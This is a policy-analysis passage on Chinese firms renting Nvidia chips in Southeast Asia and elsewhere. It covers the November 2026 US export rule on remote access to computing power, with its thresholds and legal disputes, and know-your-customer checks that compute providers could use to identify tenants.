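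Even a provider that can read every request may not know who is sending it. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude model to improve their own. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic could see what each account asked, but had to work out that the accounts belonged together.

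### The cases in Southeast Asia

Public knowledge of actual rentals comes mostly from journalists' unnamed sources and government accusations. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company was generally legal until the rule of November 2026, so not all of the reports below are accusations of wrongdoing.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained parts of their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The companies lease the machines from non-Chinese operators that own and run them. The newspaper's sources, whom it described as having direct knowledge, saw a steady move abroad after April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls on the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for China. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to serve finished models to users. DeepSeek kept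 its training in China, reportedly because it had collected enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans.

The newsletter ChinaTalk describes two further pieces of evidence. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, analyzed leading Chinese models and suggests that six of them, from four laboratories, show traces of Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled. His analysis can't distinguish between the two. Separately, the House of Representatives disclosed in November 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The applications show how much foreign capacity the two companies wanted, but not how much they were already using.

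Oracle's lease to Tencent is the largest deal to come to light. The *Financial Times* reported in the autumn of 2026 that Tencent would get about 100,000 advanced chips in several of Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers for five years. The price was about $7 billion, with about 30% due at the start. Neither company confirmed the deal or said which chips it covered. Infobae cites a calculation by Tom's Hardware that the price came to about $1.60 per chip per hour. That is about a third less than the $2.35 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100 on a one-year contract, but the comparison is rough because nobody outside the deal knows the type of chip.

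In early November the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also asked Tencent to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). If the report is right, informal pressure was enough to stop a very large rental before the new rule existed. But Oracle is American, and a foreign provider may be harder to persuade. Other large leases reportedly continue, including those of ByteDance, which has Oracle as one of its main suppliers in Asia.

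In a July 2026 post, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he added that Moonshot had accessed such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Reuters, in a report that AsiaOne carried, understood him to mean that Moonshot had used its own servers there.

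If Moonshot bought the servers, whoever supplied them may have broken the export rules, but if it only rented servers in Thailand, it may have done what INF Tech did in Jakarta, which lawyers considered legal. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not immediately respond. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a CNBC report that Moonshot was also negotiating with at least one European data center for clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, mainly to run finished models.

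Megaspeed is the most complicated case because its ordinary business is renting out chips, but the main accusation against it is smuggling. It reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024 and remains its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

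The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation (joint statement by the two departments, summarized in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). As of mid-November 2026 the departments had disclosed no charges, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* noted that the suspected diversion remained unproven.

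A week later the United States put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is a lower standard than a finding that they had done so. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it several times and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said that month that its own review had found no diversion, though it had stopped selling to Megaspeed half a year earlier.

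The Malaysian ministry later rejected part of this account. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* quotes it as saying that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centers were routine monitoring. Speedmatrix is a tenant in those data centers. The ministry is now checking with customs whether any of Speedmatrix's chips left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that any had, and Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

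The count may show whether chips are missing, but not who used the ones that stayed. Alibaba could have used most of those remotely from China. US rules allowed this until November 2026, so inspectors in 2025 may have had little reason to ask about it.

### How much computing China rents

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's computing capacity, close to the Institute for Progress's forecast of 24% for the end of the year. The share rises to about a third when ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it treats as the capacity Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models. It puts the rented part of those clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5.

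The estimate comes from a model of China's total chip supply. For capacity abroad, ChinaTalk also counted large sites that the research institute Epoch AI tracks. Sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. About 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants was at three sites in Johor, two of which belong to DayOne. ChinaTalk often has to infer the tenant. For example, it thinks DayOne's main customer is ByteDance because DayOne attributes 69% of its revenue to an unnamed owner of a leading short-video platform.

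An earlier estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), put the rented share higher, at 37%, or about 1.03 million of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It used a plausible range for each known project abroad. The range was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count was public, and wide for a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value from every range and added the values up, gave a total of 600,000 to 1.8 million rented H100-equivalents. The calculation also included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, whose size had to be guessed.

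A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated China's total from what Chinese models would need for training and everyday use, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement somewhat supports the total, but it doesn't test how much of it China rents.

The share fell from 37% to a fifth while the estimated total more than doubled, so the fall does not mean that China was renting less. If 1.2 million H100-equivalents is nearly all of the rented capacity and a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. Some of that growth is real, and some may come from the change of model. The two estimates of rented capacity are also hard to reconcile. If Chinese tenants took all of the 700,000 H100-equivalents that the Johor and Batam sites added by October, they would have had only about half a million at the start of the year, which makes the April median look high.

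ChinaTalk also changed its view of whether the rented chips could be used for large training runs. In April it thought that network delays between China and the foreign data centers probably ruled this out. This argument was weak because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, and only instructions and results have to travel between China and the data center. The *Financial Times*' sources had already described such training in Singapore and Malaysia. By November ChinaTalk considered the rented clusters suitable for frontier training.

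ChinaTalk calls its November figures illustrative. Both estimates probably work best for large sites, which tend to appear in company filings and news reports. Small rentals through resellers appear there far less often, so estimates like these would probably miss both of the 700-chip tenants in the example. For the April estimate, the author asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies based in China, but none would say.

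## US rules on renting compute to companies in restricted countries

Chinese companies could rent so much American hardware abroad because US export law treated using a machine remotely as separate from exporting it. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. When INF Tech uses a server in Jakarta, it sends instructions and receives results over a network, while the server stays there. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US rule has required a licence for many such arrangements. Lawyers mostly agree on what the rule requires, but some doubt that the government had the power to impose all of it.

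### From the 2009 opinion to the 2026 rule

In January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main body of US export rules. It said so in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency reads its own regulations. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

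BIS treated hosted software the same way. A company could let people abroad use a program running on an American server without exporting anything, provided they could not download the program or obtain its code.

The United States introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022, thirteen years after the opinion. A Chinese company could get around those controls by having a subsidiary in another country buy the chips. In October 2023 BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to shipments anywhere in the world "to or for" a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) attributes the change to purchases through foreign subsidiaries and branches. The embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, now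 include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

The word "for" was later disputed, because a server sold to Indosat is arguably sold "for" INF Tech even though INF Tech is not the buyer.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled the export of some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train Chinese companies' models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

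BIS later clarified that some of its earlier chip controls remained in effect (National Law Review, 2026). But the Diffusion Rule had also written some of the agency's older guidance into law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure which parts of that guidance still applied.

Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to American technology, including AI chips. BIS lobbied for the bill, and the House passed it in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had not become law.

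By then BIS had acted without it. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The announcement described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

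The new rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, ending the Data Center Validated End User programme and its requirements for inventory logs and reports.

### What the rule requires

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, still controls hardware. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, ships it between foreign countries, or transfers it within one needs a licence if they know the chip is going to a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The requirement also applies to servers containing such chips and to related software and technology.

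In export law, "knows" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier also can't protect itself by staying ignorant, because the rule requires it to find out how the data center checks its customers.

BIS again uses the phrase "to or for", and this time it explains "for". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the term can cover a data center customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. If a startup in Singapore trains a model under contract to a company in Shanghai, the startup's chips can count toward the limit even if nobody in Shanghai ever logs in to the cluster.

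Capacity for Chinese companies is harder to count when a developer provides them with a finished model. For example, a European developer might run its model on 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and earn 2% of its revenue there from Chinese companies. Counting all 5,000 chips would put the site at more than six times the limit, while counting 2% of them would put it far below the limit.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's rented chips over several connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Legal 500 quotes the definition with "and", so sites would have to do all three. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) paraphrases it with "or", which could include a site that only stores another's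 backups. Under either version, sites that operate separately aren't counted together, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers and stay under the limit at every one, although it couldn't use them as a single cluster.

The rule also applies to chips imported years earlier. Suppose an operator in Thailand imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks, and in 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. Although the chips wouldn't move or change owner, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator would need a licence first, even if another company had imported the chips. Suppliers that ship advanced chips without a licence must now warn recipients about this requirement.

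WilmerHale adds that American companies operating abroad get no exception. Oracle would need a licence to give a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP in Johor, just as a Malaysian operator would. Foreign server makers also can't rely on the usual *de minimis* exemption, which covers many foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

BIS will decide on licences case by case. ChinaTalk reports that the agency expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not said what factors it will consider. A data center doesn't need a licence if it uses the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

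Operators that already provided this much capacity to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also does not define "significant" computing power for this purpose, though BIS appears to mean the 12 million limit.

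A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. The rule has similar terms for the United Arab Emirates. BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its authorities work with the agency on enforcement.

In those five countries, buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as their suppliers report to BIS every month. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, quantity, date and TPP. They would give BIS a better record of new shipments than it has had. But they need not include serial numbers, so BIS could learn that a company received 5,000 chips and still be unable to tell later whether a particular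 chip was one of them.

### Where 12 million TPP falls

The 758th H100 takes a tenant just over the limit. The H200 has the same score, because TPP counts arithmetic and ignores the newer chip's larger memory. By Nvidia's published speeds, a Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, and 334 of them exceed the limit. The version in Nvidia's GB200 racks scores about 40,000. One rack of 72 chips is then

72 × 40,000 = 2.88 million TPP,

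so a tenant can have four racks, but a fifth would bring the total to 14.4 million.

This limit is low for a rule about advanced AI. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice this amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. The limit is low enough to cover many companies that only serve finished models to users. ChinaTalk regards this as one of its strengths, since even a copied or stolen model needs chips to run.

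Because the limit is on capacity, a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for one day goes well over it, while one that runs 700 H100s continuously for a year stays under it despite doing about 128 times as much computation.

In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 H100s, neither of the two tenants renting 700 chips each would require a licence on its own. But their Chinese parent is a covered company, and all 1,400 chips are plausibly "for" it. The operator should therefore need a licence, though it would have to learn about the parent to know that.

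The law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether unrelated tenants share one limit or each have their own. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a shared limit. National Law Review and Katten describe access for "a company", which suggests separate limits. With separate limits, the operator could rent 700 H100s to each of fourteen unrelated Chinese companies and fill 98% of the building without a licence. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, so BIS seems more likely to have intended a shared limit. A shared limit is also harder for the operator to comply with, because one more small Chinese customer could take the whole site over it.

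It is also unclear how large a stake a Chinese investor must hold in a customer for the limit to apply. The limit refers to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. But under a note in the rule, suppliers are to make sure that data centers check for direct or indirect "ownership or control", which Holland & Knight sees as a broader test. Jones Day describes the rule as covering any company that a Chinese entity owns or controls. A joint venture with a 40% Chinese shareholder and a local majority owner might be covered under the ownership or control test but not under the headquarters and parent test.

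### The 50% test and past shipments

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS also stated that the October 2023 control, now in section 744.23, "has never been limited" to cases where a covered company received or owned the chips. Many companies had understood it to apply only in those cases. In BIS's view, a shipment is also "for" a covered company if that company bought the chips indirectly, or if it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50% of the total compute. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advised anyone who had violated this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which usually reduces the penalty.

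An arrangement can break either the 50% test or the 12 million limit while satisfying the other, because the test depends on a tenant's share of a site and the limit depends on an absolute amount.

| Arrangement | Capacity for Chinese companies | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant with 700 of 10,000 H100s | 11.1 million TPP | No | No, 7% |
| Two tenants under one parent, with 1,400 of 10,000 H100s | 22.2 million TPP | Yes | No, 14% |
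| One tenant with 600 of 1,000 H100s | 9.5 million TPP | No | Yes, 60% |
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | About 92 million TPP | Yes | Depends on what else the site holds |

An operator can change a tenant's share of a data center without changing how many chips the tenant has. If the data center with 1,000 H100s adds 201 more for other customers, the share of the tenant with 600 falls from 60% to just under half. In the Jakarta case, INF Tech's share similarly depends on whether the site means its 32 racks, the building or everything Indosat runs there.

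Nvidia reportedly requires its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to companies that aren't Chinese, but this condition seems to apply to a provider's business as a whole. A provider with four equal data centers could give one of them entirely to a Chinese tenant and still sell 75% of its capacity to others. It would meet Nvidia's condition, but in BIS's view the chips in that data center would have needed a licence.

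This reading matters most for past shipments. The 2023 control took effect on 17 November 2023, so BIS has effectively told suppliers that they may have broken the law at any time in the following three years. For example, if ByteDance was the main user of a data center in Malaysia, every supplier that shipped chips there and knew about the lease could be at risk.

BIS can point out that the word "for" has been in the regulation since 2023. The 2009 opinion doesn't settle the matter, because it was about the service of providing computing capacity, while section 744.23 is about shipping the hardware. The opinion and BIS's reading of section 744.23 can both be correct. A company that sends a server to Indonesia has exported the server, and BIS may ask who benefits from that export.

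On the other side, the regulation's wording contains no percentage, and suppliers had no way to know that half was the dividing line. Legal 500 states that US controls did not previously stop data centers from giving remote access to restricted countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) states more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". The government also gave little warning through its conduct. US officials reportedly raised concerns about Oracle's lease to Tencent, but the public reports don't mention a claim that the lease was illegal.

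BIS has a much stronger case when the tenant was lined up before the chips were sold. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before it sold the racks to Indosat, so it is natural to say the racks were for INF Tech. BIS's case is weak if an operator bought chips for general use and signed a dominant Chinese tenant a year later, because the supplier could not have known about the tenant when it shipped the chips.

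### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS issued the new rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be using that law to regulate a service (foreign companies providing computing capacity to their customers) as well as chip exports, and doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule. The firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as expanding BIS's authority. If BIS already had this power, it is unclear why it lobbied for a bill to grant it.

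BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There are good arguments for this view. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles. Its regulations also defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country well before anyone applied the idea to rented chips. The bill does not necessarily mean that BIS lacks this authority, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, partly to avoid lawsuits.

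BIS's position is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. A licence for a new shipment to a data center with large Chinese tenants looks much like other end-use controls. The operator in Thailand that rents its old chips to a company in Beijing is a harder case. One can call this a change of end user, but the bank and the Beijing company both rent a service from the same operator, and BIS said in 2009 that its regulations did not cover such a service.

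The 90-day provision looks weakest because an operator whose chips have served the same Chinese tenant since 2025 isn't exporting anything, and neither the use nor the user has changed. This may be why BIS did not say which prohibition the licence would lift, and threatened these operators with restrictions on future exports instead of declaring their current leases illegal.

If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would probably settle most of these doubts for the future, but it would not by itself determine what section 744.23 meant in 2024.

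### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not apply to chips in American data centers. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company renting in Virginia needs no licence, however many chips it uses, and raises the possibility that Chinese developers will now rent there in large numbers. This is an odd result for a rule meant to protect American computing power, since a company in Shanghai that loses access to 2,000 H100s in Johor could lawfully rent 2,000 from the same American provider in the United States.

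The omission arises because the rule applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Sending a chip from an American factory or importer to Virginia involves none of these. A Chinese tenant's remote use of that chip is then only a service, so the 2009 opinion applies. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but a clarification may not be enough. The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with access itself, would be a more natural basis for a domestic limit.

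Leaving out domestic data centers has some advantages. The provider is under American law and can't use a foreign government to shield itself, so US officials could order it to produce records or cut off a customer. Heim and Egan make much the same case for controlling rented access. On this view, it is better for a Chinese developer to train in Virginia, where the US government can in principle find out about it, than in a country where it can't. But this only helps if the government asks for the information, and the rule requires no reports on Chinese tenants in American data centers. The 2023 order that would have made cloud providers report large foreign training runs is no longer in force.

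### How much the rule could slow Chinese developers

ChinaTalk has tried to estimate how many months the rule delays growth in the computing capacity available to Chinese companies. If that capacity would have reached a given level in March without the rule but reaches it in June with the rule, the delay is three months. The estimate covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, because it is meant to reflect the training of the most advanced models.

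In this model, each 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops delays China's capacity by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls the percentage stopped the rule's effective reach. It depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many of those BIS allows under license, and how much of the rest continues through evasion.

Suppose the rule covers 95% of the rented capacity, BIS licenses 30% of that, and a quarter of what remains leaks through front companies and intermediaries. These percentages are invented for illustration. The reach is then

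0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50,

which would mean a delay of a little over five months. If BIS instead licensed 60% and half of the remainder leaked, the reach would be

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.19,

and the delay would shrink to about two months. The legal text is the same in both cases. ChinaTalk thinks that the rule covers nearly all of the large Chinese rentals it can see, and finds that uncertainty about reach accounts for about half the spread in its results.

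The estimate covers chips, not model quality. ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in computing capacity, because developers that are behind can learn from the leaders' published work, train on the outputs of the leaders' models, or steal the weights. A five-month delay in capacity could therefore mean a shorter delay in what Chinese models can do. The estimate is also only as reliable as ChinaTalk's count of rented chips, which changed a good deal between April and November 2026.

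Restrictions could also send customers to other suppliers and reduce US influence. Heim and Egan worry specifically that customers could move to providers in less regulated countries. The new rule partly addresses this because it also applies to foreign providers. An operator in Peru or Kazakhstan that buys Nvidia chips has the same limit as one in Malaysia, so a Chinese customer gains little by switching to a provider in another country.

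The customer can still switch to chips that the United States doesn't control, as Chinese authorities already encourage. If companies like Tencent can no longer rent Nvidia's chips, Chinese chip designers get large customers with few alternatives, and the money and experience from those orders may help the designers improve.

In the short run, Chinese chips are a poor substitute for rented chips in large training runs. ChinaTalk notes that rented chips are in much larger clusters than those China builds from its own production. The same BIS rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. The rule could therefore well slow Chinese developers for a year or two but strengthen their suppliers in the longer term. ChinaTalk's model runs to the end of 2028, so it is better suited to estimating the short-term effect than the long-term one.

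Foreign operators could lose a lot of business. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing abroad by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That is more than thirty times the 120 megawatts that Oracle planned to lease on Batam, though small next to the 56 gigawatts of data center capacity expected in the United States by the end of 2026. Operators who have built for these tenants have a strong reason to apply for licences, and some may be tempted to accept a customer without examining who owns it. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or put companies on the Entity List in response.

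The Commerce Department must enforce the rule but did not write it. ChinaTalk reports that critics had accused Commerce of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. A week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had stepped down over the diversion scandal. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether Commerce will now enforce the rule. BIS has also become slower at processing licences. For a new data center, a delay has much the same effect as a refusal, since the chips can't ship without a licence.

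The threat of future export restrictions matters little to an operator whose data center is already full, if it has a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant and doesn't plan to buy more American chips soon. To deter such an operator, BIS would have to find out about the lease, establish who is behind the tenant and then be willing to impose a heavier penalty, such as adding the operator to the Entity List.

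## Checking who the customer is

An operator can find out who is behind a tenant by using know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed to identify their clients. A KYC check establishes a customer's identity, owners and purpose before doing business, and again when any of these change. Cloud providers have usually asked for much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that companies told the Commerce Department they had no standard set of questions for new customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

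Customers who want a large cluster get more attention. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that rentals worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. A front company with a rich parent company would pass that check. A fuller check has six steps.

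| Step | Evidence | Who can supply it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, names of directors | The customer; the company registry | A genuine company can be a front |
| Ownership | Shareholder records at each level, up to the ultimate parent and the people in control | The customer; registries in several countries; sometimes its bank | Nominees hold shares for someone else; some registries are closed |
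| List screening | Names of the company, its owners and its directors | Governments that publish the lists; screening firms | Unlisted companies pass |
| Declared use | A statement of purpose, accounts, sources of funding, the customer's own clients | The customer; its auditors and investors | A false statement can be plausible |
| Logins | Named users, login records, network addresses | The operator, or only the tenant if it rents bare metal | An approved user can work for someone else |
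| Renewal | New shareholder records, notices of a sale, changes in the number of chips | The customer; registries; the operator's billing system | A change can stay hidden until the next check |

### From a company's name to its parent

The two 700-chip tenants discussed earlier, one in Singapore and one in Dubai, share a Chinese parent. Each tenant's reseller starts by asking for incorporation papers and a list of directors, which the local registry confirms. Both tenants pass this check because they are real companies.

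Finding out who owns the customer takes more work. Suppose the Singapore company belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to the parent in China. The Singapore registry may show only the holding company, so the reseller also needs records from the British Virgin Islands. If the holding company's shares are in a local lawyer's name, the reseller also needs to know whom the lawyer represents. After BIS issued guidance in June 2026 on its older chip controls, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace beneficial owners wherever their customers operate.

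A beneficial owner is usually a person, while an ultimate parent is a company. US anti-money-laundering rules define a beneficial owner as someone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The 12 million TPP limit in the remote access rule depends instead on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Percentages can mislead in both directions. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the tenant, its share of the tenant's profits is

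0.60 × 0.60 = 36%,

but it can outvote everyone else at both levels, so it controls the tenant. Conversely, five shareholders with 20% each all fall below the 25% line, even if one backer in Shanghai gave them the money. BIS has told exporters to treat a listed company's large minority stake, or directors shared with it, as a warning sign. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the agency also acknowledged that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries.

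A reseller that skips this work and only compares names with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list will approve both tenants, because neither is on a list. It can also approve a listed company's subsidiary, because the rule that would restrict the subsidiary is suspended. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) explains that in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms they own at least 50% of. BIS suspended this Affiliates Rule that November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) and has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). Even in force, the rule would cover the two tenants only if their parent was listed, whereas the remote access rule covers Chinese companies whether or not they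 are listed.

If both resellers trace ownership properly, each finds a Chinese parent whose rental is below the limit, so neither sees an obvious need for a licence. Someone with both results must notice that the parent is the same company and add the two rentals together. Katten therefore advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group across linked sites. Here, the operator needs the ultimate parent's name from each reseller, because the tenants' names don't match.

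The declared use can give another clue. At the $2.35 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100, 700 chips cost

700 × $2.35 × 8,760 hours ≈ $14.4 million

a year. If the Singapore tenant has twelve employees and sells accounting software, the reseller should ask where the money comes from and who will use the model. Audited accounts or a letter from an investor may answer the question. Egan and Heim would have providers report customers whose source of funding is unclear. The reseller should also ask about the customer's own clients, since work for a Chinese company can count toward the limit.

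A customer's statement of purpose is weak evidence of what it will do with the compute. A company can say it is building a translation service and then train something else, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy is unlikely to find out from the paperwork. The statement is more useful after something has gone wrong, since a written lie gives the operator grounds to end the contract.

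### Accounts that change hands

After a company passes every check, its employees still need access to the machines. An operator can require each user to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves its identity to the server cryptographically. A stolen password alone is then not enough to log in, but the key identifies the device and the account, not the person using them. Much of the work on a cluster also runs through programs that log in with their own stored keys.

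Someone who steals a customer's credentials inherits its good record. The thief would struggle to use a large cluster for long, though, because the customer would soon notice the missing capacity or the bill, which for 700 H100s would be nearly $40,000 a day at the same price. Stolen accounts are more useful for small jobs or for sending requests to a trained model, where the thief can spread the activity over many customers' accounts.

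A lent account is harder to detect because its owner cooperates. The Singapore tenant could create accounts for fifty engineers at its parent in China and pay every invoice on time. Network addresses might reveal this, and Egan and Heim list them as a warning sign, along with large data flows to a country of concern. But the engineers could connect through a computer in Singapore, and the operator would see only a local address. If the tenant rents bare metal, it also keeps the login records, so the operator would have to request them from the company it suspects.

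Approval also becomes outdated. A Chinese company might buy an approved tenant six months into a three-year lease, or a covered company might sell its cloud subsidiary to friendly investors while the subsidiary's staff, funding and work stay the same. BIS wrote the ownership check in the remote access rule partly to prevent such "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review (2026). An operator can catch a sale by requiring the tenant to report new owners promptly and by asking for updated records every year. It should also repeat the check when a tenant wants many more chips. A spinoff is harder to catch, because the new shareholder records may be accurate even if the old parent has kept its influence through contracts or loans.

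### KYC above a compute threshold

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the United States require compute providers to carry out thorough know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest customers. The checks would apply above a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They suggested starting at about the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time, and reported that this training had cost an estimated $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods and the risks changed.

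Providers could estimate each customer's running total of compute from billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. They would warn the customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off access if it reached 100% without completing the check.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, as in the 2023 executive order. A tenant running 25,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed reaches 50% of the threshold on about day 58, 80% on day 94 and 100% on day 117. After the first warning, at 50%, the provider has nearly two months to find out who owns the tenant. Each of the 700-chip tenants would need more than eleven years to reach 10^26, so the provider would probably never examine them under this scheme.

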